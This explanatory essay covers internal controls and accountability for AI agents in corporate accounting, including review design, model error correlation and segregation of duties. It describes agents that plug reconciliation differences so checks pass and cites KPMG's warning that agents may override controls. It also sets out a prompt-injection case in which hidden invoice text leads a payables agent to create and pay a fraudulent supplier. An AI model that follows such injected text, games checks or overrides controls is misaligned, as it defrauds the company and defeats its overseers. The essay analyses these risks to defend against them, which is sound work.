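Sampath, who manages finance projects at one of the Big Four firms, makes the same argument and cites Orr's employer for it, so the two are not independent sources. His main example is a client whose system approved payments that met every threshold but were based on wrong data, so the client overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. As Sampath says, the officer had little basis for signing, because the control had checked the payments against the thresholds without checking the data. But the thresholds were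 fixed, and accounting software from the 1990s could have made the same mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person protects the reputation of the technology.

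Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks.

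Elish finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. They responded to a stall by pulling the nose up. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Elish objects that engineers divided control between pilots and computers while the law still held the pilot responsible.

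Elish also sets limits on the idea. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians. She suggests this was because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. Her article is about perceptions of blame and does not address legal liability.

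Those criteria give a mixed result for an accounting reviewer. Accounting errors usually surface slowly, which gives investigators time to look beyond her. But she often could have found the error, because the documents existed somewhere in the company. That makes her more like the Air France pilots, who had enough information to act but were badly placed to use it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a person who reviews 300 AI proposals a day. It treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and concludes that a company relying on such a reviewer "has designed for blame rather than for control." It recommends fixing the step where the bad information entered, rather than the step where a tired person was supposed to catch it.

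### Who answers for a wrong accrual

Suppose an agent drafts a year-end accrual of $2.1 million for December freight, based on the autumn average. The carrier had emailed the logistics team in November about a holiday surcharge, but the agent never saw the email. The reviewer's screen shows the amount, the previous year's figure and a note that the estimate is in line with recent months. She approves it along with 70 others that day. The company files its annual report in February, and in March the carrier's invoices arrive, totalling $3 million. The $900,000 shortfall is material. Because the company had the surcharge notice before it filed, the shortfall is an error in the published accounts rather than an estimate that turned out badly.

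The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. She signs nothing that goes to the SEC, so she mostly risks her job. Whether she deserves the blame depends on whether the control failed in operation or in design, a distinction auditors already make. If the procedure told her to check for rate changes and she didn't, the control failed in operation. If a competent person following the procedure exactly would also have approved the entry, the design was deficient, and she wasn't responsible for that.

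A company has some reason to blame the reviewer rather than the process, because retraining one reviewer costs less than redesigning it. Either kind of deficiency can be a material weakness, so the label does not make the problem smaller. In ICFR, a moral crumple zone would probably look like a design failure that the company reports as a reviewer's lapse.

The controller decides what the reviewer's screen shows and how many accruals she must approve in a day. If those choices made a real review impossible, the controller is responsible for that design. Crowe's *AI for ICFR* treats human approval as the standard wherever AI output could affect estimates, so removing the reviewer would not have been an obvious alternative.

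The chief executive and chief financial officer answer to investors and regulators for the certification. The Act's criminal penalties apply only to officers who certify a report knowing that it falls short. But an honest mistake can still cost them money, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay that was based on misstated figures, even if the executives were not at fault. The missing expense inflated profit, so their bonuses may have been too high.

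Responsibility may also lie with whoever configured the agent to use the autumn average. Sampath describes what happens when an auditor asks who monitors such a tool: finance points to IT, and IT points to the vendor. He thinks finance must set the parameters, because only finance can determine what a reasonable accrual is. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the agent, under strict liability, which applies even to people who took reasonable care. That would stop a company from hiding behind its agent's "decision", but it could also leave a junior analyst who accepted the default settings to take the blame for the system's failure.

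The vendor controls the model but usually bears the least blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) observes that putting a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users while providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. A company using the model may have a contract claim against the vendor, but its officers cannot delegate their certification to it.

This allocation comes from rules and incentives, not from court decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its work. Shareholders filed 17 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, almost 10% of all federal securities filings, according to a count cited by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). But Orr writes that almost all AI-related suits have accused companies of exaggerating their AI, and in March 2026 knew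 of none that arose from using AI in financial reporting.

### Officers have always relied on other people's word

The obvious reply to Li is that no chief executive of a large company has ever been able to reconstruct its accounts. By Schliesser's definition, the accounts of a company with 400 subsidiaries were already opaque in 2003 to the person who signed them, even though humans did all the preparation.

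Companies deal with this through sub-certifications, in which employees lower down attest to their own part of the report before the officers sign. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92% of 102 companies surveyed in late 2025 collect sub-certifications every quarter. One in four collect them from 51 people or more, and half include control owners among the signers. Defenders of the existing system can add the AI's owner to that list, and that person can describe how the company tested the agent. They can also point out that companies don't require payroll software to explain its output.

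The second part of the reply is that a named person who will take the blame has a reason to demand time, staff and better screens. Cunningham's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), lists restatements, early warning and reporting quality among the areas where the Act brought benefits. But the Act introduced the auditor's test of controls as well as the officers' certifications, so the benefits cannot all be credited to the certifications.

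*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) estimated that companies attested to effective controls about six times as often in their Section 302 reports as in their Section 404 reports. It concluded that the 404 tests gave investors information that the attestations lacked. The sixfold figure is rough because it comes from inverting a regression coefficient, but the finding is some evidence against the SEC's proposed exemptions.

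The incentive has had little visible effect on AI so far. In EY's survey, only 3% of companies asked sub-certifiers whether their information used AI, and 3% gave them mandatory recurring training. Many reported that sub-certification had rarely or never identified a concern. Deloitte reports that 25% of organizations have a fully implemented AI governance program and 21% have a mature one for autonomous agents. The EY survey predates COSO's guidance, so companies may simply be slow to adapt.

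Sceptics also argue that officers could rely on people they didn't supervise closely because those people had duties and something to lose. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, apply this point to delegation in general, arguing that fiduciary duties and accountability let people trust a human agent even when oversight is limited. The legal scholar Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, concludes that nothing should run a business unless it can bear duty and accountability. An accrual agent is far from running a business, but it does replace a clerk who worried about being wrong. The agent's owner can do some of that worrying, provided they have few enough agents to know each one well.

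### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If naming a responsible person pushes companies to fund review, reviewers should have at least as much time for each item after an agent takes over the preparation, at a minimum for material estimates. If the sceptics are right, each reviewer will approve more items, and every required signature will still be there. Companies already have workflow logs that would show which is happening, but few have a reason to publish them.

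The first material weaknesses that companies attribute to AI-prepared entries will also be informative, because companies usually describe how they plan to fix a weakness. If many companies promise to retrain reviewers without changing the reviewers' workload or what reviewers can see, that would support Elish's account. The SEC's proposal might provide another test, because only companies above its $2 billion threshold would need an auditor's opinion. Researchers could compare restatements at companies just above and just below the threshold, which would otherwise be similar.

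An auditor could easily test understanding by picking ten approved accruals and asking the reviewer what would have made her reject each one. Few standards require anything like this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that audits under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, check whether processes exist but do not address what the staff understand. AS 2201 does at least cover the reviewer's competence.

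However, a reviewer might explain an accrual well and still miss the surcharge, while another who does not know how the agent works might catch it by calling the carrier. A more direct test is to compare detection rates, the share of errors each reviewer finds. If reviewers who cannot explain the AI's estimates catch as many errors as those who can, the sceptics are wrong about what makes an approval useful.

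## The view that checks should move from single items to the AI system

Some accountants would test the AI system as a whole instead of having a person approve every entry it prepares. The system would post routine items without review, and people would check only the items it is likely to get wrong. A reviewer's ability to explain each accrual would then matter less, because no one would review most of them.

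KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), a summary of a conference panel, predicts a gradual move in this direction. Companies now rely heavily on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the AI's output. KPMG expects more automated controls to take over as confidence in the models grows.

The best argument for checking the system is that software repeats its mistakes. A tired clerk who miscodes one invoice will probably code the next one correctly, but a system with a wrong setting will miscode every invoice of the same kind. In one of COSO's examples, a shared services center used AI to match sales and purchases between companies in the same group. A wrong currency setting sent several matches to the exceptions list and delayed the month-end close by two days. The center responded by adding an automatic check of its exchange rates every morning. If staff had only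 cleared the exceptions one by one, they would have met the same problem a month later.

Automated checks can also cover more items. KPMG mentions AI agents that audit every employee expense report, where people used to check a small sample. A reviewer will probably find more errors in an hour by checking thirty doubtful matches than by checking thirty ordinary ones.

All of this assumes that the company can tell which items are doubtful. If the system treats a wrong item as routine, the item goes straight to the ledger, and so does every other item with the same fault.

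### Five ways to check an AI system

On the KPMG panel, Alphabet's controller, Amie Thuener, outlined five ways to control an AI system. COSO's guidance listed the same five two months later:

- human review, which can mean redoing all of the AI's work or only sampling the exceptions;
- performance testing, in which the company runs the system on test items whose right answers it already knows;
- multi-model validation, in which it compares the output with that of another AI model or a conventional algorithm;
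- data analytics monitoring, in which it watches the output for anomalies and gradual changes;
- third-party validation, in which an outside party tests or certifies the system.

The two lists have the same items in the same order, so they probably come from the same discussions among companies and audit firms. They are better treated as one opinion. COSO lets each company choose a combination that suits the risk, the complexity of the system and its other controls.

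Both lists still include human review. At the same conference Anita Doutt, a senior accountant on the SEC's staff, said that AI models need continuous monitoring, not just periodic checks. Her remark gives some support for testing systems, but she also stressed audit trails, and KPMG adds in its account that human judgment remains essential.

### How auto-posting works

COSO's clearest example of this approach is an agent that reconciles accounts and posts some matches without review, with safeguards that follow a set order.

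The company starts by validating a confidence threshold. The agent scores each proposed match, say from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.97 does not mean the match has a 97% chance of being right. So the company runs the agent on past items with known correct matches and counts the errors at each score level. It then sets the threshold so that the error rate among matches scoring above it is low enough to accept.

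The agent posts a match only if the score exceeds the threshold and the match triggers no policy exception, such as an amount over a fixed limit or a supplier whose bank details changed last week. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide. For a matched invoice, that context should include the invoice itself.

Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company keeps a record of it. Afterwards, staff sample the agent's postings to confirm that they are still accurate. COSO also recommends separating the people who can configure the agent from those who review its output, and periodically redoing some reconciliations by hand.

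Here, the maker-checker control has moved from individual entries to the threshold setting. One person proposes a new threshold, and others must agree before it takes effect. Changing the threshold deserves more care than any single entry because it can affect thousands of them.

COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which a company lets the system post more and more without review. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 matches a month. At a threshold of 0.95 it posts 9,000 of them and gets 9 wrong. At year-end the queue is long, so the company lowers the threshold to 0.90. The agent now posts another 600 matches, of which 12 are wrong. Errors in the ledger have more than doubled, from 9 to 21, but the accuracy shown on a dashboard will fall only from 99.9% to about 99.8%.

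After the change, staff should take a separate sample from the 600 postings that the new threshold let through, 2% of which are wrong. If they choose at random from all 9,600 postings, only about one item in sixteen will come from those 600.

For financial reporting, the size of errors matters as well as their number. Nine wrong matches could add up to $900 or $9 million, so the company needs a limit on the amounts an agent may post in addition to a confidence threshold.

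A confidence threshold catches only the errors the agent is unsure about. If the agent misreads the $48,000 packaging invoice as $84,000 but gives the match a high score, the match never reaches the review queue. The company can find such errors only if people compare a sample of the confident postings with the original documents, so it would miss them if its staff reviewed only exceptions.

### Why one test is not enough

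The test of one works for a conventional matching rule because the rule's result doesn't depend on what the invoice looks like. A generative model's accuracy can depend on the invoice's layout, wording and scan quality, so a correct result on one invoice is weak evidence that the model will get the next one right.

In another COSO example, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs and much less so on scanned faxes. A test of one would have passed if the auditor had picked a clean PDF. The team added a step that identified the type of document and sent the doubtful faxes to people.

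Later, a vendor updated the software that turned the scans into text, and accuracy fell. The team caught the drop in its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a fault in place for up to three months, and restoring the old version does not correct what the system has already misread. An accounting team in this position would also need to recheck the affected entries before filing its report.

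To replace the test of one, a company needs to test the system on a population of items, and several things determine whether the result means anything:

- People must establish the right answers without seeing the AI's output, or the test will partly measure whether they agreed with it.
- The items should resemble the real work, including the awkward parts of it: credit notes, poor scans, new suppliers, foreign currencies and duplicate bills.
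- The company should calculate error rates separately for each type of item, because a high average can hide a type that the system usually gets wrong.
- The test should include items the system ought to have recorded and might not, since COSO wants evidence of completeness as well as accuracy.
- The company should not use the items it tuned the prompt or threshold on, as the system will probably do better on those than on new ones.

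Someone also has to decide beforehand how many errors are tolerable, then test enough items to tell whether the system stays within that limit. The company must repeat the test after a change in the model, the prompt, the threshold or the incoming data. In COSO's example of an expense-monitoring model, performance below a set level triggers retraining. People then compare the new version with the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off before it goes live.

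COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change. A company might set tolerances for accuracy, data leakage, bias and the speed of model changes, and judge the system against all of them together. Auditors already accept controls that occasionally fail. But a good result on data leakage cannot make up for a bad one on accuracy. For ICFR, the question is still whether a material misstatement could get through.

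### What the missing accrual shows about item-by-item review

COSO's case "The Vanishing Accrual" supports this third view better than it supports keeping things as they are. After a supplier switched to quarterly billing, the AI drafted no accrual for it. A careful accountant who reviewed every accrual the AI did draft would have found nothing wrong, because this supplier had no entry on her screen.

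A confidence threshold would not have helped either, since a missing entry has no score. A performance test might also have missed the problem, because the system would have passed if the company had tested it on past invoices from suppliers with steady monthly billing.

The month-end variance analysis caught the omission because it started from the expected total rather than from the AI's entries. None of the team's remedies (the alerts, the controller's review of the logic and the variance thresholds) requires a person to approve individual accruals.

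The case is an illustration in a guidance document, so it is not evidence of how often companies catch such omissions. The analysis also worked only after the month had ended, but an alert on the supplier's first missing invoice could have come weeks earlier.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

Multi-model validation looks the most like a maker-checker control of the items on COSO's list. One model prepares the entry, a second prepares it again from the same documents, and the company sends any disagreement to a person. This helps less if the two models make mistakes on the same items.

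Let *m*₁ be the probability that the first model gets an item wrong and *m*₂ the probability that the second does. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong with probability *m*₁*m*₂. If their errors are related, statisticians measure the relationship with the correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and, for two models with equal error rates, 1 when they always fail together. The probability that both are wrong is then

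*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, which is how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The table uses two models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| ρ | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors on which the second also fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
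| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A second model with ρ = 0.5 still catches some errors, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate the joint error rate by a factor of more than five. Citibank had the same problem with its three approvers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on using several AI validators together, defines ρ this way. It advises treating validators from the same model family as highly correlated, up to ρ = 1, unless evidence shows otherwise.

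*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) is more optimistic, claiming that a vote among eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still make only 3.4 errors per million. The paper's own formula does not support this. It limits the system's error rate to ρ times a single agent's error rate plus (1 − ρ) times the rate for a vote among independent agents, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.99 that limit is almost 5%, so the formula does not show that eleven agents are any better than one.

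If two models misread the same invoice, one as $84,000 and the other as $43,000, comparing their answers will still flag the error. Out of 1,000 items at ρ = 0.5, the first model gets 100 wrong, and the second also fails on 55 of those. Suppose that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Then 33 of the first model's errors pass the comparison and 67 go to a person. If the models' errors were independent, only 6 would pass.

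### How often language models make the same mistakes

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

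Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. So if a controller buys the two best models on the market to check each other's work, both may miss the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion with another method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models by capability and compared each with models of similar capability from other developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

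Goel and his co-authors also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A company that asks a second model to approve the first model's entry rather than prepare its own also faces this bias.

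Both of these studies used models that are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen reports an average ρ, as used in the formula above, of 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones. At those values, two models that each err on 10% of items would both be wrong on about 5.2% and 4.4% of items, respectively.

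Choosing models from different providers made little difference. On the easier mix, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families, and on the harder questions the gap almost vanished. All 15 models failed together on 3.3% of the easier mix, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent. That 3.3% is only 16 questions, and the paper has a single author.

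Companies might do better by choosing models that behave differently from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their writing together, since texts that share patterns compress better together. On ten sets of questions, the excess of shared failures over chance was about half as large for the least similar pairs of models as for the most similar. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

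Most of these tests used questions with a few fixed answers, whereas an accrual is an estimate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unknown quantities. Averaging one model's repeated answers to a question removed their random scatter but not the error in the average itself, and different models erred in the same direction on the same questions. The errors in the models' averages correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

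*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These figures compare the sizes of errors, so they cannot go into the formula. But they suggest that a second model would be a poor check on an accrual for December freight, especially if neither model had seen the carrier's email.

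### When a second model does help

Studies disagree about how strongly the errors of different vendors' models correlate. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models correlated at 0.90 on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. A company therefore has to measure ρ for its pair of vendors on its own invoices, using items whose right answers it knows, rather than rely on a published figure.

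How the company uses the second opinion matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong option. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a company sent every disagreement to a person, a wrong answer would escape review only when all 15 models agreed on it, which could happen on at most 1.6% of the questions. People would have many more items to review, but a majority could not overrule a single model that was right.

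A second reviewer may find different errors from the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software and documentation that one model had written. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by a strong outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different models. The best pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

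Checks that work in different ways seem to share fewer errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that examines an argument step by step with two that judge it as a whole. Of the 15 problems on which at least one method erred, all three erred on only two. The sample is small, but the result fits the long experience of accountants, who check a ledger against a bank statement because the bank prepared the statement separately.

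The most useful second check on an invoice may be a conventional algorithm rather than a language model. COSO's multi-model validation allows for this kind of comparison. If the AI misreads the invoice, a rule that compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record draws on two records that the misreading did not affect. Two models that read the same smudged scan can make the same error, however different the models are. Removing that shared cause would require a separate source for the amount.

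The second check also has to run. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote among several AI models corrected 36 of 37 individual failures. It missed the other one after a server error left the vote one model short. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tests how well AI models find errors planted in companies' financial statements. In that test, 40 of 108 calls to one model failed, and Panda left the model out of the main comparison. An accounting department cannot leave out a control that fails to run, so it needs a rule that sends an item to the queue whenever the second model gives no answer.

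### Entries that pass the check and are still wrong

Suppose a company pays a supplier $12,400 twice by mistake, and its bank reconciliation shows an unexplained difference of that amount. The close cannot finish until the difference is zero, so the agent posts $12,400 to miscellaneous expenses. The ledger now matches the bank statement, debits equal credits, and every automated check passes, but the company should have asked the supplier for a refund.

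Accountants call this a plug, and people did it long before AI. An agent told to clear differences can easily do the same without trying to deceive anyone, because the check tests only whether two numbers are equal. If the company keeps adjusting its prompts until more reconciliations pass, it may be selecting prompts that produce plugs. The company should therefore count the entries to miscellaneous and suspense accounts and check what document supports each one.

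In 2025 the research company Penrose Labs created AccountingBench, an early test of AI on a full set of accounts. It measured how well popular models could close a real business's books, using a year of its financial records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* presented the results as a sign that such models were not suited to accurate accounting. A test over several months is harder than a set of separate questions because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected error stays in the accounts.

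Models have improved a lot since then, and the newer tests are harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and accruing expenses, in ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 grading criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. With eight attempts at each task, no model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once, or more than 2.6% every time.

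Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes about seven in ten failures of the top three models to faulty reasoning, not to missing information. A model might find a discrepancy, then omit it from the final journal entry or contradict it there. An automated check of the entry alone would have no basis for flagging the error, but someone who compared the entry with the model's working notes could catch it.

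Claude Fable 5 also met only 11.8% of the criteria with a spending limit of $1 per task, against 56.4% with a limit of $50. A manager who cuts the AI budget mid-year could therefore weaken a control without changing the prompt or the model. Companies that validate an agent should require approval to change its spending limit, as they would for its other controlled settings.

An AI judge graded the tasks and agreed with human experts 97% of the time, but it was given the accountants' criteria for a correct answer to each task. Nobody has such criteria for this month's real accounts, so the result doesn't show that AI could check AI's work on them as reliably.

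*FinBalance* (2026) comes closer to a check that a company could run itself. A model receives a synthetic company's documents for one period and must produce both the journal entries and the final balance sheet. A program can then post the entries and compare the resulting balance sheet with the model's. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports significant gaps between the two. The comparison needs no answer key, so it would work on live accounts, and it shows when a model wrote a plausible balance sheet without deriving it from its entries. It would not reveal a missing invoice, which would be absent from both the entries and the model's balance sheet.

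DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports higher scores on a different set of tasks, but no model exceeded 85%. DualEntry and the companies behind APEX-Accounting all have a commercial interest in the subject. None of these scores measures the error rate on routine postings, so an agent that fails most month-end tasks could still match simple invoices almost perfectly.

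The case for posting without review is therefore much stronger for some entries than for others. The company can test the agent on thousands of past invoice matches, and a purchase order provides a separate source for the amount. A year-end estimate has few past cases to test on and often no second source until the supplier's bill arrives, which may be after the company has filed.

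## The view that separation must be built into access and authority

Even careful review gives little protection if the AI agent can complete the transaction without it. A controller may require a person to approve every payment an agent proposes, but if the agent's login can also release payments, the rule depends on the agent following it. The payment system would not stop the agent from paying before approval, changing the amount, or paying an invoice the reviewer never saw.

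Proponents of this view want a company to decide what an agent can do before deciding who checks its work. The payments news site PYMNTS argues that the biggest risk from finance agents is their authority, not invented figures, because an agent can do great damage while staying within its permissions. The most detailed account of this view is *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) by Uniqus Consultech, a consultancy that advises companies on such controls.

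### An agent that can create a supplier and pay it

The manufacturer that owes its packaging supplier $48,000 could replace its payables clerk with an agent and, to save time, let it create suppliers, enter invoices and release payments. An invoice for $48,000 then arrives from a packaging company the manufacturer has never used. The PDF contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, for any software that reads it to register the sender as an approved supplier. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The agent follows the instruction, creates the supplier with the bank account printed on the invoice, enters the invoice and pays it, without anyone at the company seeing any of these steps.

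Creating a supplier helps decide whom the company will pay, so it is part of authorization. Entering the invoice is recording, and releasing the payment is custody. The agent therefore holds three of the four duties, or all four if it also reconciles the bank account.

| Permission | Duty | What the company should do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create suppliers and change bank details | Authorization | Remove it from the agent | An employee, who confirms the details with a contact the company already trusts |
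| Enter invoices | Recording | Leave it with the agent | The agent, with an automatic match to the order and delivery record |
| Release payments | Custody | Remove it from the agent | Treasury |
| Reconcile the bank account | Reconciliation | Never give it to this agent | An accountant |

A company that can remove only one of the agent's permissions should probably start with the supplier list. If the agent can still create suppliers, the treasurer who releases payments sees an approved supplier, an invoice and a ledger entry that agree, but all three came from the agent. She may well release the money. An agent that can pay but cannot change the supplier list can still pay a bill twice. That money goes to a real supplier, who will usually return it, though Citibank found that recipients don't always.

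Uniqus Consultech would give a payables agent no power to edit the supplier list. Someone would independently verify each change to a supplier's bank details, and the company would hold the change before the next payment run. Any attempt by an agent to change those details would trigger an alert. Criminals who pose as a supplier by email steal money by getting the supplier's bank details changed.

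Even without access to the supplier list, the agent might be able to add a supplier indirectly, by submitting an onboarding form that creates one automatically. Managers regularly review which permissions each user holds, but Uniqus Consultech points out that such reviews do not by themselves show what an agent can do through its tools. A company could find out by asking the agent, in a test copy of the system, to add a supplier by any means it can.

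The same conflict occurs on the sales side. An agent that proposes a credit memo, which reduces what a customer owes, should not also be able to approve and post it.

Removing permissions brings back some of the work the company hoped to save. But most companies add suppliers much less often than they receive invoices, so it takes a person far less work to check every new supplier than to check every invoice.

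### Separate logins and least privilege

Accounting software can enforce these rules only if it can tell the agents apart. Many automated jobs run through a shared service account, a login that belongs to no particular person or program. If one agent creates suppliers, another enters invoices and a third pays them, all through the same account, the software records a single user doing everything. A rule that forbids one user to both create and pay a supplier would block every payment, so someone would soon turn it off.

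KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared accounts also weaken the audit trail, because an investigator cannot tell which agent did what. KPMG suggests that companies ask whether each agent has its own user ID and role. Uniqus Consultech would also forbid agents to use an employee's login, because the log might then show that a clerk created a supplier while she was on holiday. Where agents must share a technical account, Uniqus wants the log to link each action to a workflow, a version and an approver.

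Each agent should have only the access its task requires, a rule known in security as least privilege. Employees often have more access than they use, and this may do no harm for years because they have no reason to open the supplier list, for example. An agent is more likely to use whatever access it has. If it is told to clear all unpaid invoices by Friday and one of them lacks a supplier record, it may create the record itself. KPMG warns that agents focused on finishing a task may exploit loopholes or override controls.

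Separate logins do not make the agents independent. KPMG notes that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it at once, while people on a team bring different perspectives. The hidden text that misled the supplier agent would probably mislead an invoice agent built on the same model. A later agent may not check an earlier agent's output at all, because that is not part of its task. Buying models from different vendors helps less than one might expect, since their errors are also correlated. At least one of the duties should therefore go to a person or to a conventional rule that no agent can change.

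Many companies also use an orchestrator, an agent that gives tasks to other agents. Even with few permissions of its own, it can control the whole transaction if it can instruct both the agent that adds suppliers and the agent that pays them, because it then has, in effect, their combined authority.

An orchestrator may also choose who approves the result. In one of COSO's examples, an AI system that assigned internal audit work to reviewers sent a control-testing project to a junior employee because someone had tagged staff expertise incorrectly. The company added a second check for high-risk work. A company could also keep the list of approvers in software that the orchestrator cannot edit, so that an agent never picks its own checker.

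Companies have less control over agents built into accounting software they buy. The vendor's SOC 1 report may not cover risks specific to agents, according to KPMG, and the buyer may be unable to see how the vendor controls the model.

### Conflicts that appear only across systems

Suppose the manufacturer sets up suppliers in its procurement system, records invoices in its accounting system and releases payments through its bank's website. An agent with one permission in each would pass three separate access reviews. A reviewer would see the conflict only by comparing the three lists of permissions.

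PwC describes an unnamed technology company that had agents in four systems. An agent in Salesforce, the sales system, prepared quotes. When a deal closed, an agent in Oracle posted the revenue, another in SAP bought the outside services needed to deliver the order, and a fourth in Workday updated the salespeople's commissions. No agent had conflicting permissions. After nine months, internal auditors found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal.

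PwC treats this as a segregation conflict that existed only between systems. It recommends evaluating duties over the whole transaction and giving each transaction a shared identifier that staff can follow across systems. This advice is sensible for the manufacturer but fits PwC's own case less well, because four agents already divided the work and none of them hid anything from the others. The company did not compare each commission with the final margin on the deal, and dividing the work among more agents would not have fixed that. The case may also be an illustration rather than an account of a real client.

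### Approvals that cover one transaction

In many systems an approval is just a status on a record. If an AI agent can edit the record afterwards, a treasurer may approve a $48,000 payment to one bank account and the agent may send it to another. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes a design in which the agent cannot pay anyone. It can only submit a proposal that states the amount, the recipient, the payment network and a few other details. A separate program, which follows fixed rules and is not a language model, checks the proposal against the company's limits and confirms that the required people have approved it. If the proposal passes both checks, the program issues a token, which is a signed digital permission.

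The payment system carries out proposal *I* at time *t* only if the token τ meets four conditions:

Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, *h*(*I*)) = 1, *t* < *t*_exp, and Unused(*n*_τ) = 1.

The token must be genuine, and it must match *h*(*I*), a short code computed from the details of the proposal that changes if any of those details change. The token must also be used before its expiry time, *t*_exp, and its serial number, *n*_τ, must not have been used before. If the agent swaps the bank account after the treasurer approves, the code no longer matches and the system refuses to pay. If the agent submits the same payment twice, the second attempt fails because the serial number has already been used.

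Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on made-up transactions in treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. These included 36 attacks, such as substituting the recipient or reusing an approval. When the agent could reach the payment system directly, all 36 succeeded. In another version, the software running the agent checked the company's rules before each payment. This stopped payments that were too large or lacked an approval, but let through 20 attacks, including every change made after the check and every reused approval. The token design stopped all 36 attacks, and all three versions accepted the eight legitimate transactions.

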